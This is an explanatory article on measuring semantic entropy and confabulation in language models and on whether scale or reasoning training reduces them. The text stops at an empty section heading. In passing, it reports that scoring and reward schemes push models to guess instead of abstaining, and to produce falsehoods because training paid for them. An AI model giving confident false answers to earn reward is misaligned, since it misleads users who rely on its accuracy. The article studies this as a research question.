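# Whether model scale or reasoning training reduces semantic entropy and confabulation in language models

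## Confabulation, model scale and reasoning training

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. All of them sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Some hallucinations stay the same every time a user asks the question, while others change even when the wording is identical, so that the model gives one date on the first try and another on the second. Hallucinations that change in this way are called confabulations. Researchers usually look for them by sampling several answers to the same question and measuring how much the answers differ in meaning, which is called semantic entropy.

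Developers can make a model more capable by enlarging it or by training it to reason at length before it answers. Researchers disagree on whether either step reduces confabulation, partly because their studies often measure different things.

### Why one question can bring several answers

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that answer. The model therefore has a distribution of possible answers to each question rather than one stored answer, and each reply is one draw from that distribution.

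A model's distribution over answers initially comes from pretraining, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a predictor on a very large body of data. Most of the probability tends to settle on one answer when the data states a fact many times, but it can spread over many equally plausible answers when the fact is rare. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Their theory links such errors to the rarity of facts in the training data. For example, if a fifth of birthdays appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

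A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for three candidate tokens become roughly 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5, and roughly 47%, 33% and 19% at temperature 2. At temperatures close to zero, the software picks the most likely token nearly every time, so the answer becomes repeatable.

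At a very low temperature, a model with no good information about a birthday may repeatedly give the same wrong date, so a consistent answer is not necessarily well founded. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore sampled answers at temperature 1 to see how much they varied, and took one further answer at 0.1 as the model's best attempt, which they used to judge its accuracy.

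### Hallucination, confabulation and consistent error

"Hallucination" refers to false or unsupported output, whatever its cause. Farquhar and colleagues thought the term too broad to be useful and focused on confabulations, a subset they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details, such as the random seed used in sampling.

Their example is a medical question, "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that acts on a mutant protein, KRAS G12C. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes confabulated KRAS G12D, a different mutation of the same protein. A user who asked once and got G12C would not have known that the model might answer incorrectly the next time.

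A consistent error is a false answer that the model gives in nearly every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took the model's answer at temperature zero, sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5, and counted an error as consistent only if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Whether an error counts as consistent depends partly on the settings, since one repeated in all 15 samples at temperature 0.5 might not be repeated in all of 50 samples at temperature 1.

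Farquhar and colleagues set confabulation apart from false answers with other causes:

- errors learned from the training data, such as common misconceptions;
- falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, because training paid for them;
- systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation.

These errors all look alike to a reader, but asking the model the same question again exposes only the arbitrary ones. Farquhar says in the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* that the method will not catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

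A model's tone is also a weak guide to whether its answer is correct. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but 75.3% of wrong answers were unhedged, as were most correct answers.

A model can also abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary tests discourage abstention. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Developers who tune models to score well on such tests therefore tune them to guess instead of abstaining.

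Farquhar and colleagues concluded in 2024 that confabulation was a principal category of language model error. They tested LLaMA 2, Falcon, Mistral and GPT-4, all now several generations old. Developers have since changed both the size of models and the way they train them, so that conclusion may no longer hold.

### Model scale

Scale usually means the number of parameters, the numerical values a model learns during training. One count was enough for older models, but many recent ones use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides part of the network into blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. These models have a total parameter count and a much smaller active count, the number of parameters used to process any one token.

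*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters in total and about 13 billion active. It needs as much compute per token as an ordinary 13-billion-parameter model, but its capacity to store knowledge depends on its total parameters. The gap is far wider in Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, according to the developer's announcement, Kimi (2026). Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* gives the active count as 104 billion. If confabulation comes largely from facts the model never stored well, total parameters are probably the more relevant measure of scale, and a study that ranks models by active parameters could put them in the wrong order.

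People also use "scale" more loosely for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. This depends on both the amount of training data and the size of the model. Companies often publish neither figure for commercial models, and the information that is public tends to be coarse. For example, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Claims that "bigger" commercial models confabulate less are therefore often about newer or more expensive models.

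### Reasoning training

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes two stages of training. Pretraining produces a raw text predictor. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, then teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Reasoning training is the part of this second stage that teaches a model to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers.

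*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives an unusually full public description of the method. The company started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, the same model family that produced the three birthdays. For each training question, mostly in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 attempts at temperature 1. Simple rules scored the attempts on whether the final answer matched the known solution, whether the program passed its tests, and whether the text followed the required format. The intermediate steps were not graded. Training then made the attempts that scored above their group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

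During training, the model's chains of thought grew longer and began to include checks of its work and attempts at other approaches. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer across several attempts raised that to 86.7%. Voting can only help when the attempts differ, so the model's answers to some questions still varied from sample to sample even after this training.

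This approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it uses tasks whose outcomes a program can check instead of human feedback. It suits math problems better than questions about the lives of obscure people. When only correct final answers are rewarded, "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. DeepSeek's final R1 model was also trained on general questions, with other rewards for helpfulness and safety.

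Once a model can reason in this way, a user or developer can often choose how much it reasons, which is called its reasoning budget. Kimi, for instance, launched K3 at "max" thinking effort and promised low and high settings later. A larger budget lets the same model write more before it answers, whereas reasoning training changes the model itself, so an experiment on one is weak evidence about the other.

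Scale and reasoning training are also separate ways to improve a model. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's article, lists pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the raw model predicts text, beside an index of overall capability. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Because the index measures capability and not truthfulness, these scores don't show whether scale or reasoning training does more to reduce confabulation.

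### Four quantities behind one question

"Does it reduce confabulation?" can mean at least four things:

- **Average semantic entropy:** how far a model's sampled answers spread over different meanings, averaged over all questions.
- **Overall error rate:** wrong answers as a share of all questions asked.
- **Guess rate:** of the questions a model does not answer correctly, the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining.
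- **Share of error due to variance:** how much of a model's error comes from answers that shift between samples, and not from a steady lean towards something false. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, call this error-incoherence.

Two hypothetical models show how semantic entropy and confabulation can differ. Each answers the same 100 questions five times. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that semantic entropy for five samples ranges from zero bits when all five agree to 2.32 bits when all five differ.

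| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same right answer five times | 40 | 75 |
| Questions with "I don't know" five times | 20 | 5 |
| Questions with five different wrong answers | 20 | 15 |
| Questions with the same wrong answer five times | 20 | 5 |
| Average semantic entropy | 0.46 bits | 0.35 bits |
| Overall error rate | 40% | 20% |
| Guess rate | 67% | 80% |
| Share of error due to variance (simplified) | 50% | 75% |

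In the last row, every error on a scattered question counts as variance, which is cruder than the published measure but enough to show the direction.

The larger model is better on the first two measures, since its answers spread less and it is wrong half as often. It is worse on the guess rate because it rarely declines when it lacks the answer. It fails to answer 25 questions correctly and guesses on 20 of them. A larger share of its errors are also arbitrary, since scale has removed most of the consistent errors but only a quarter of the confabulations. One researcher could therefore correctly report that the larger model confabulates less, on 15 questions instead of 20, and another that confabulation makes up more of its error.

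Semantic entropy can also fall without a drop in the error rate. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that a model that is consistently wrong has zero semantic entropy. If the larger model repeated a single wrong answer to each of its 15 scattered questions, its average semantic entropy would drop to zero while its error rate stayed at 20%. Five identical refusals also count as perfect agreement, so a model can lower its entropy by declining more often.

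Real models can also rank differently on accuracy and on avoiding hallucination. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 375 billion total and 23 billion active parameters. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the model was much better at avoiding hallucination than three closed commercial models but less accurate than all three.

There are four main positions on whether scale or reasoning training reduces confabulation. One is that scale helps, since Tan and colleagues found that errors that vary between samples become much rarer as models grow, although consistent errors do not. Another is that larger models still answer hard questions inconsistently. Hägele and colleagues report that these models make fewer errors overall, but that variance accounts for at least as large a share of their remaining error on the hardest questions as it does in smaller models. Some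 expect reasoning training to help because a model that checks and revises its work has a chance to discard a stray answer before giving it. Others expect it to hurt because rewarding only correct final answers teaches a model to produce an answer even when it has no basis for one.

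## How semantic entropy is measured from sampled answers

Entropy measures how unpredictable a draw from a probability distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Entropy computed over a language model's exact words is misleading, because a model that is certain of the capital of France may still write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital is Paris", which count as three different outcomes. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) therefore introduced semantic entropy, which treats answers with the same meaning as one outcome. Farquhar and colleagues revised the method in 2024.

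### Sampling, clustering and computing the entropy

The first step is to ask the model the same question M times, changing only the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers at temperature 1 and told the model to reply in one brief but complete sentence. They limited each token choice to the 50 most likely tokens, then to the most likely of those that together held 90% of the probability. These limits remove the rarest continuations, so the entropy describes a slightly trimmed version of the model's distribution.

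Another model then clusters the answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same cluster only if each entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" entails "Sotorasib targets a form of KRAS", but the vaguer answer does not entail the more precise one, so they go into separate clusters.

The comparison has to include the question, because "Paris" entails nothing on its own but, as a reply to "What is the capital of France?", means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." Kuhn and colleagues joined the question to each answer and passed the pair to DeBERTa-large, a model of about 1.5 billion parameters trained to recognise entailment. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and both answers and asked it to label the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral, because its labels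 agreed well with those of human raters.

In both versions, the program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with one member of each existing cluster. If the two answers entail each other, the new answer joins that cluster. If it matches no cluster, it starts a new one. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, and usually far fewer because most answers fall into a few clusters.

The last step adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster and computes the entropy of the totals. For a question x, with s standing for an answer and c for a cluster:

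p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over the answers s in cluster c

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), summed over the clusters c

The formula averages −log p(c | x) over all the meanings. This quantity is small for a likely meaning and large for an unlikely one. The result is in nats with natural logarithms or bits with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of clustering with two hypothetical models that assign the same three probabilities to their answers about the capital of France.

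| | Model with three meanings | Model with two meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with probability 0.5 | Paris | Paris |
| Answer with probability 0.4 | Rome | It's Paris |
| Answer with probability 0.1 | London | London |
| Entropy over exact wordings | 0.94 nats | 0.94 nats |
| Semantic entropy | 0.94 nats | 0.33 nats |

Clustering doesn't change the entropy for the model that alternates between Paris and Rome. For the other model, it merges "Paris" and "It's Paris" into one cluster, which has a probability of 0.9. That cluster contributes 0.095 nats and London contributes 0.230, so the entropy falls from 0.94 to about 0.33 nats.

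Semantic entropy is harder to measure for a paragraph than for a sentence, because two samples may cover different facts without contradicting each other. When Farquhar and colleagues tested biographies written by GPT-4, they split each biography into separate claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and they computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. The test covered 150 claims about 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but no extensive biographies online.

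### Estimating the cluster probabilities

The formula needs the probability of every possible answer, but a researcher sees only the answers that the model happened to give. The simplest solution is discrete semantic entropy, which uses the share of samples in each cluster as its probability. If six of ten answers name one date, three name another and one names a third, the entropy is:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90 nats

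For ten sampled answers, semantic entropy ranges from zero, when all ten have the same meaning, to ln 10, or 2.30 nats, when each has a different meaning. It can be zero even if every answer is wrong.

The probability-weighted version uses the probability of each answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. This product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer, so a long answer can have a very low probability even if the model gave each token a high one. Researchers often correct for this with length normalisation, which replaces the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

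Length-normalised values are not true probabilities, and their sum can exceed one. Suppose a model gives the one-token answer "Paris" with probability 0.5. It also gives a six-token sentence with the same meaning. The sentence's first token has probability 0.4 and the other five have probability 0.98 each, so its real probability is 0.36 and the two answers together have probability 0.86. Length normalisation replaces 0.36 with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, 0.84, which raises the cluster's total to 1.34. The entropy formula then produces a negative term, although entropy can never be negative. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by dividing each cluster's total by the sum over all clusters, so that the values add up to one.

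They acknowledge that length normalisation has little theoretical justification. It assumes that long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones, which is not always true. In Kuhn and colleagues' experiments, it had a large effect on a dataset with both long and short reference answers and none on a dataset where nearly all were short.

The choice between the weighted and discrete versions seems to matter less. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared the cluster probabilities from both versions for five models on four datasets. In each of the 20 model-dataset combinations, the two versions differed on average in how they assigned at most about 5% of the probability. Token probabilities helped when a very rare meaning happened to be sampled, because the weighted version gave it less weight. Discrete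 semantic entropy is therefore a reasonable substitute when a company does not release token probabilities.

Other differences between implementations can change the result much more. The formula that Kuhn and colleagues printed in 2023 averages −log p(c | x) over the clusters found, counting each cluster equally. For clusters with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 1.20 nats, whereas the 2024 formula gives 0.33. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) averages over the individual draws, so a meaning sampled six times counts six times, and it uses neither length normalisation nor renormalisation. Semantic entropy values from two papers may therefore not be comparable, even when both are reported in nats.

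### Early results

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four openly available OPT models, ranging from 2.7 billion to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from the datasets TriviaQA, which the models answered without a supporting passage, and CoQA, which supplies a passage containing the answer. They counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer.

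With ten samples per question, the largest model produced an average of 1.89 distinct meanings on TriviaQA questions it answered correctly and 3.89 on those it got wrong. The difference on CoQA was smaller, with 1.27 for correct answers and 1.77 for wrong ones. CoQA supplies a passage with each question, which may reduce guessing and explain why the wrong answers varied less.

Researchers usually measure how well an uncertainty score detects errors by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy reached 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the distinct meanings among the sampled answers reached 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA, so the number of meanings accounted for most of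 semantic entropy's performance above chance on TriviaQA.

A sampling temperature of 0.5 gave the best results. Lower temperatures produced too little variety to reveal uncertainty, while higher ones made the answers less accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues later tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on 400 questions from each of five datasets. The datasets covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and elementary mathematics. The researchers withheld any supporting passages because, with them, the models were right too often for a useful study of confabulation.

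When asked what the protein STARD10 does, LLaMA 2 70B said in different samples that it regulates the cell's internal skeleton, chromosome recombination or lipid metabolism. The reference answer is that it transfers lipids. Semantic entropy was high because the samples differed in meaning. On another question, about a sector of the construction industry, the samples differed only in wording. Entropy over exact wordings wrongly flagged that answer as a confabulation, while semantic entropy did not.

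Across the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for naive entropy, which is computed over exact wordings. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal states scored 0.687. These results support measuring uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings.

### Detecting errors versus having low entropy

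Farquhar and colleagues also found that semantic entropy worked about equally well across model families and at sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81. This does not show that larger models are no more consistent than smaller ones, or that size makes no difference to confabulation.

AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the answers of one model. Halving the entropy of every question would not change the ranking or the AUROC. A small model with an average semantic entropy of 1.2 nats and a large one with an average of 0.3 could therefore both have an AUROC of 0.80. In both models, wrong answers would tend to have higher entropy than right ones, but the larger model's answers would vary much less overall.

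Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy's advantage over other scores grew with model size. This result concerns how useful the measure is for finding errors in larger models, and doesn't show whether entropy itself falls with size. Testing that requires comparing average entropy across models on the same questions and with the same settings.

### Too few samples

Absolute entropy is harder to measure than rankings by entropy, partly because a small sample usually misses some of the meanings a model could produce, which makes the estimate too low. If a model is equally likely to name any of 365 days as someone's birthday, the true entropy is ln 365, or 5.90 nats, but ten samples can never give an estimate above ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

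The error is smaller when there are fewer possible meanings. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the standard large-sample approximation: on average, the estimate is too low by about (r − 1)/2n nats for r possible outcomes and n samples. With five meanings, the shortfall would be roughly 0.2 nats for ten samples and 0.02 for a hundred. The Miller–Madow correction adds this amount back, using the number of meanings seen in the samples as r. It raises the estimate for the 6/3/1 split from 0.90 to 1.00 nats. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) applies the correction to multiple-choice questions, where clustering only requires grouping answers by letter.

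McCabe and colleagues instead borrow a method from ecology, where researchers use the number of species seen only once to estimate how many they have missed. In the 6/3/1 example, one of the ten answers has a meaning that appears only once, so the method estimates that about a tenth of the probability belongs to meanings not yet sampled. It scales the observed shares down to 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09, then gives extra weight to the rarer meanings because a sample of ten could easily have missed them. This raises the entropy estimate from 0.90 to 1.06 nats.

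This rule fails when all ten answers have different meanings, because it then assigns all the probability to unseen meanings. McCabe and colleagues therefore make a second estimate of the number of meanings, based on how strongly the answers entail one another, and use the larger of the two.

They tested the correction on five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. The true entropy is unknown, so they used the probability-weighted estimate from 100 samples as the reference and measured how much ten-sample estimates differed from it. The table gives the mean squared error for two of the models, where lower is better.

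| Dataset | Gemma 3 12B, uncorrected | Gemma 3 12B, corrected | Mistral 7B, uncorrected | Mistral 7B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 1.37 | 0.68 |
| POTATO | 0.35 | 0.24 | 1.71 | 0.71 |
| BioASQ | 1.79 | 0.69 | 2.04 | 0.73 |

The correction had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. Without it, the same ten-sample procedure had a typical error on SQuAD 2.0 of about 0.4 nats for Gemma and 1.2 for Mistral. Small samples probably miss more of the variation in a model whose answers vary widely than in one whose answers vary little, so they understate the difference between the two.

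McCabe and Huang (2026) note in *SENECA* that no estimator of entropy is unbiased for every distribution, and that reducing the bias can make individual estimates less stable. Their estimator searches for a value for the total probability of unseen outcomes that is consistent with the observed sample. In simulations with 72 distributions and ten samples each, it had the lowest average error of the methods tested whenever there were more possible outcomes than samples.

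*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) makes better use of each sample through Bayesian estimation. The method starts with a range of possible distributions over meanings and updates how plausible each one is as answers arrive. It also rules out some distributions entirely, because a meaning must be at least as probable as all the different answers already seen with that meaning combined. If the model gave "Paris" with probability 0.95, the method excludes every distribution that gives that meaning a probability below 0.95. The final estimate is the average entropy of the remaining distributions.

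The method can stop early on easy questions and take more samples on hard ones. On average, it needed 59% as many samples as the earlier estimators to detect errors equally well. It can work with one sample, because a single answer with a probability close to 1 implies that the entropy is close to zero. With one sample per question from Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, it had an AUROC of 0.688, whereas the ordinary method gives 0.5 because one answer always forms one cluster. But the new method needs token probabilities and a set of training questions from which it learns how many meanings are typical.

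### Clustering errors

Measured entropy is too high when clustering splits answers that mean the same thing, and too low when it merges answers that conflict.

In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, LLaMA 2 70B was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the method split the answers into separate clusters and flagged a confabulation. The paper prints three sampled answers, one with the year and two with the full date, which would give a discrete estimate of 0.64 nats. The estimate would be zero if the clustering ignored the extra detail. Whether to ignore it depends on what the user wanted to know.

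Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 hand-labelled answers and found that it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) gave entailment models 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence. The average similarity was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose these pairs to expose a weakness, so the result is not a typical error rate, but it suggests that a language model can appear uncertain merely because its answers vary in length.

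McCabe and colleagues had a person sort GPT-4o-mini's answers by meaning and compared the results with automatic clustering. On questions where the person found only one meaning, a language model used as the judge matched the person's judgment on 80% of answer pairs, and a smaller entailment model matched it on 89%. Because both methods separated some answers with the same meaning, even a perfectly consistent model could have a measured semantic entropy above zero.

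Some researchers replace entailment with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts have similar numbers. This takes less computation because a program processes each answer once instead of comparing every pair with a language model. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) clusters answers by the distances within and between groups of embeddings. However, sentences about the same subject can have similar embeddings even when they contradict each other. Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in correct answers, such as by replacing Paris with Madrid, and found an average similarity of 0.91 between the original and contradictory versions.

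To solve this, they trained an encoder that takes each answer together with its question as input. They sampled answers from Llama 3.1 8B and used another language model to mark them right or wrong. The encoder learned to place correct answers to the same question close together and incorrect answers far from correct ones. Using it in existing uncertainty methods improved error detection in 120 of 126 tests, and the best version had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. The training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which is false for questions such as "Name a continent".

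Semantic entropy can also be high because a question has several correct answers. McCabe and colleagues built POTATO, one of the datasets in the table above, entirely from such questions. A model that names a different Beethoven work each time has high semantic entropy but makes no errors. Comparisons meant to measure confabulation should therefore use questions with one correct answer.

Software bugs can also cause errors. Ciosek and colleagues found two in Farquhar and colleagues' code. One occasionally put two identical answers into different clusters. The other left out the probability of the token that ends a reply, so the probabilities of the answers sometimes added up to more than one.

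### Comparing different sample sizes and temperatures

The maximum discrete entropy is log M, so it rises with the number of samples. Five completely different answers give 1.61 nats, while ten give 2.30. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* therefore divides the entropy by log M, which puts every result on a scale from 0 to 1. The 6/3/1 split then scores 0.39, and completely different answers score 1 however many are sampled.

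This puts studies with different sample counts on the same scale, but their results are still not fully equivalent. If a model's answers split evenly between two meanings, the score is 0.50 with four samples, 0.30 with ten and 0.15 with a hundred, although the model's behaviour is the same. It is safest to compare models using the same number of samples for each.

"Normalised" can also refer to different calculations. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) divides by the logarithm of the number of answer classes rather than the logarithm of the number of samples. By that calculation, the 6/3/1 split has a normalised entropy of 0.82 instead of 0.39.

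Temperature also affects entropy. Suppose a model has three possible answers, each a single token, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1. The entropy is 0.90 nats at that temperature, but would be 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 1.04 at temperature 2. A study that sampled a small model at temperature 1 and a large one at 0.5 could therefore find substantially lower entropy in the large one even if both models had the same probabilities at temperature 1. This is a particular concern for commercial models whose temperature users cannot change.

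### Measuring reasoning models

A reasoning model almost never writes the same chain of thought twice, so clustering its complete outputs would put nearly every sample into its own cluster, even if all of them reached the same conclusion. Researchers therefore usually cluster only the final answers. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026), for example, samples several chains for each question and computes a normalised entropy over their final answers.

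Each answer sampled from a reasoning model needs its own newly generated reasoning chain. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) cut off chains from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 8B at several points, told the models to conclude, and sampled eight endings from each point. The answers varied less at later cutoffs, and by the end of the chain they varied little, whether they were right or wrong. Resampling only the answer from one finished chain would therefore make almost any reasoning model look consistent.

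The token probabilities of a final answer are hard to interpret because they describe how likely the answer is after one particular reasoning chain, whereas semantic entropy requires its probability across all the chains the model might have written. Counting the final answers from separately sampled chains avoids this problem.

Comparing only the final answers can miss disagreement in the reasoning. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that was asked in which city a company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of its four answers were New York, but one chain of reasoning reached that answer through the brokerage Smith Barney, another through a supposed company called "Smith & Nance", and the third through the advertising firm Ogilvy. The model had no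 consistent basis for its main answer, which the researchers classed as a hallucination.

Their method, RACE (Reasoning and Answer Consistency Evaluation), first uses a separate 8-billion-parameter model to reduce each chain to its essential steps. It then adds up four scores with equal weight:

- how often the main chain's steps contradict the other sampled chains;
- how much the final answers differ, using a variant of semantic entropy called SINdex;
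- how poorly the main chain predicts the sampled answers;
- how many of the people, places and other entities in the full chain are missing from the shortened one, as a sign of speculation.

SINdex groups answers by embeddings and gives less weight to clusters whose members are less alike. Wang and colleagues compared RACE with SINdex and ordinary semantic entropy on seven reasoning models, using five samples at temperature 1 and four sets of factual questions. They also tested Qwen2.5 14B, which has no built-in thinking stage, first answering directly and then prompted to think step by step. The table shows the AUROC for some of the models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

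| Model | Semantic entropy | SINdex | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.550 | 0.745 | 0.776 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.553 | 0.782 | 0.810 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not tested | 0.754 | 0.767 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, direct answers | 0.698 | 0.733 | 0.759 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, step by step | 0.769 | 0.772 | 0.799 |

Ordinary semantic entropy was only slightly better than chance for the reasoning models. SINdex did much better using only their final answers, so those answers must still have contained useful information. The two methods form and weight clusters differently, so the experiment does not isolate the cause of the improvement. Writing out the steps does not by itself explain the poor results, since semantic entropy worked well when Qwen2.5 was prompted to write out its steps.

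RACE outperformed SINdex in most tests, usually by a few hundredths, though SINdex did better for QwQ 32B on SQuAD. With RACE, generating and scoring the extra samples took about 49% longer than producing a single response, compared with 41% with SINdex. Wang and colleagues left out main responses whose reasoning was unfinished after 2,048 tokens, which may have removed some of the harder questions.

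RACE helps find unreliable answers, but its total score does not measure semantic entropy. Only one of its four component scores concerns how much the answers vary, and the fourth applies only to reasoning models. The closest equivalent for comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one is the discrete entropy of their final answers, using the same questions, clustering method, temperature and number of samples for both.

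## The case that larger models answer more consistently

A larger model can store more facts. If a small model has only a weak record of when a treaty was signed, it may give different years when sampled repeatedly. A larger model trained on the same text is more likely to have retained the date and to put most of its probability on one answer, usually the right one.

Suppose a small model is asked when an event happened, and it gives the correct year a probability of 0.4 and three wrong years 0.2 each. Its semantic entropy is 1.33 nats, and 60% of its samples are wrong. If a larger model gives the correct year 0.9 and a single wrong year 0.1, its entropy is 0.33 nats, and 10% of its samples are wrong. On this view, the same shift occurs on more questions as models grow, so average entropy and the error rate fall together.

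Few studies compare average semantic entropy across several sizes of one model family on factual questions. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The researchers sampled ten continuations at each step of a solution, from Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters and Vicuna models with 7 billion to 33 billion. Semantic entropy stayed largely stable as the models grew, and sometimes fell. But the tasks were finding unusual uses for everyday objects, proposing research ideas and writing stories, which all have many good answers, and the researchers treated high entropy as a sign of creativity.

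*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), which also covers open-ended tasks, found instead that larger models in a family generally produced more varied meanings, in both code and ordinary language, and attributed this to their higher quality. Neither result shows what happens on factual questions. Much of the case that larger models answer more consistently therefore rests on evidence about accuracy, token entropy and calibration, along with a few studies that sampled answers repeatedly without computing semantic entropy.

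### Stored knowledge and accuracy

Larger models usually make fewer factual errors, but the improvement can be small and uneven. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) tested Phi-3 models with 3.8, 7 and 13 billion parameters on three question sets. As model size increased, the share of hallucinated answers fell from 65% to 58% and then 54% on NQ Open. On HotpotQA it fell from 69% to 60%, then rose to 64%, and on WebQA it stayed between 46% and 50%. The largest model is less than four times the size of the smallest, so the test covers a narrow range.

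How much size helps also depends on the kind of knowledge a request requires. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave models programming requests that no code could satisfy. When the request was theoretically impossible, the hallucination rate fell from 84% among the smallest models to 32% among the largest. Size helped much less when the request involved a plausible software package that didn't exist. DeepSeek-V3.2, which was the largest model tested, with 671 billion parameters, hallucinated on every prompt about nonexistent JavaScript (npm) and Rust packages.

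This fits the argument about stored facts, but also limits it. A model with more capacity can retain the famous impossibilities that textbooks and articles discuss. But no document lists every package name that doesn't exist, so to identify a false one, a model has to detect that it has no record of the name.

### Token entropy and model size

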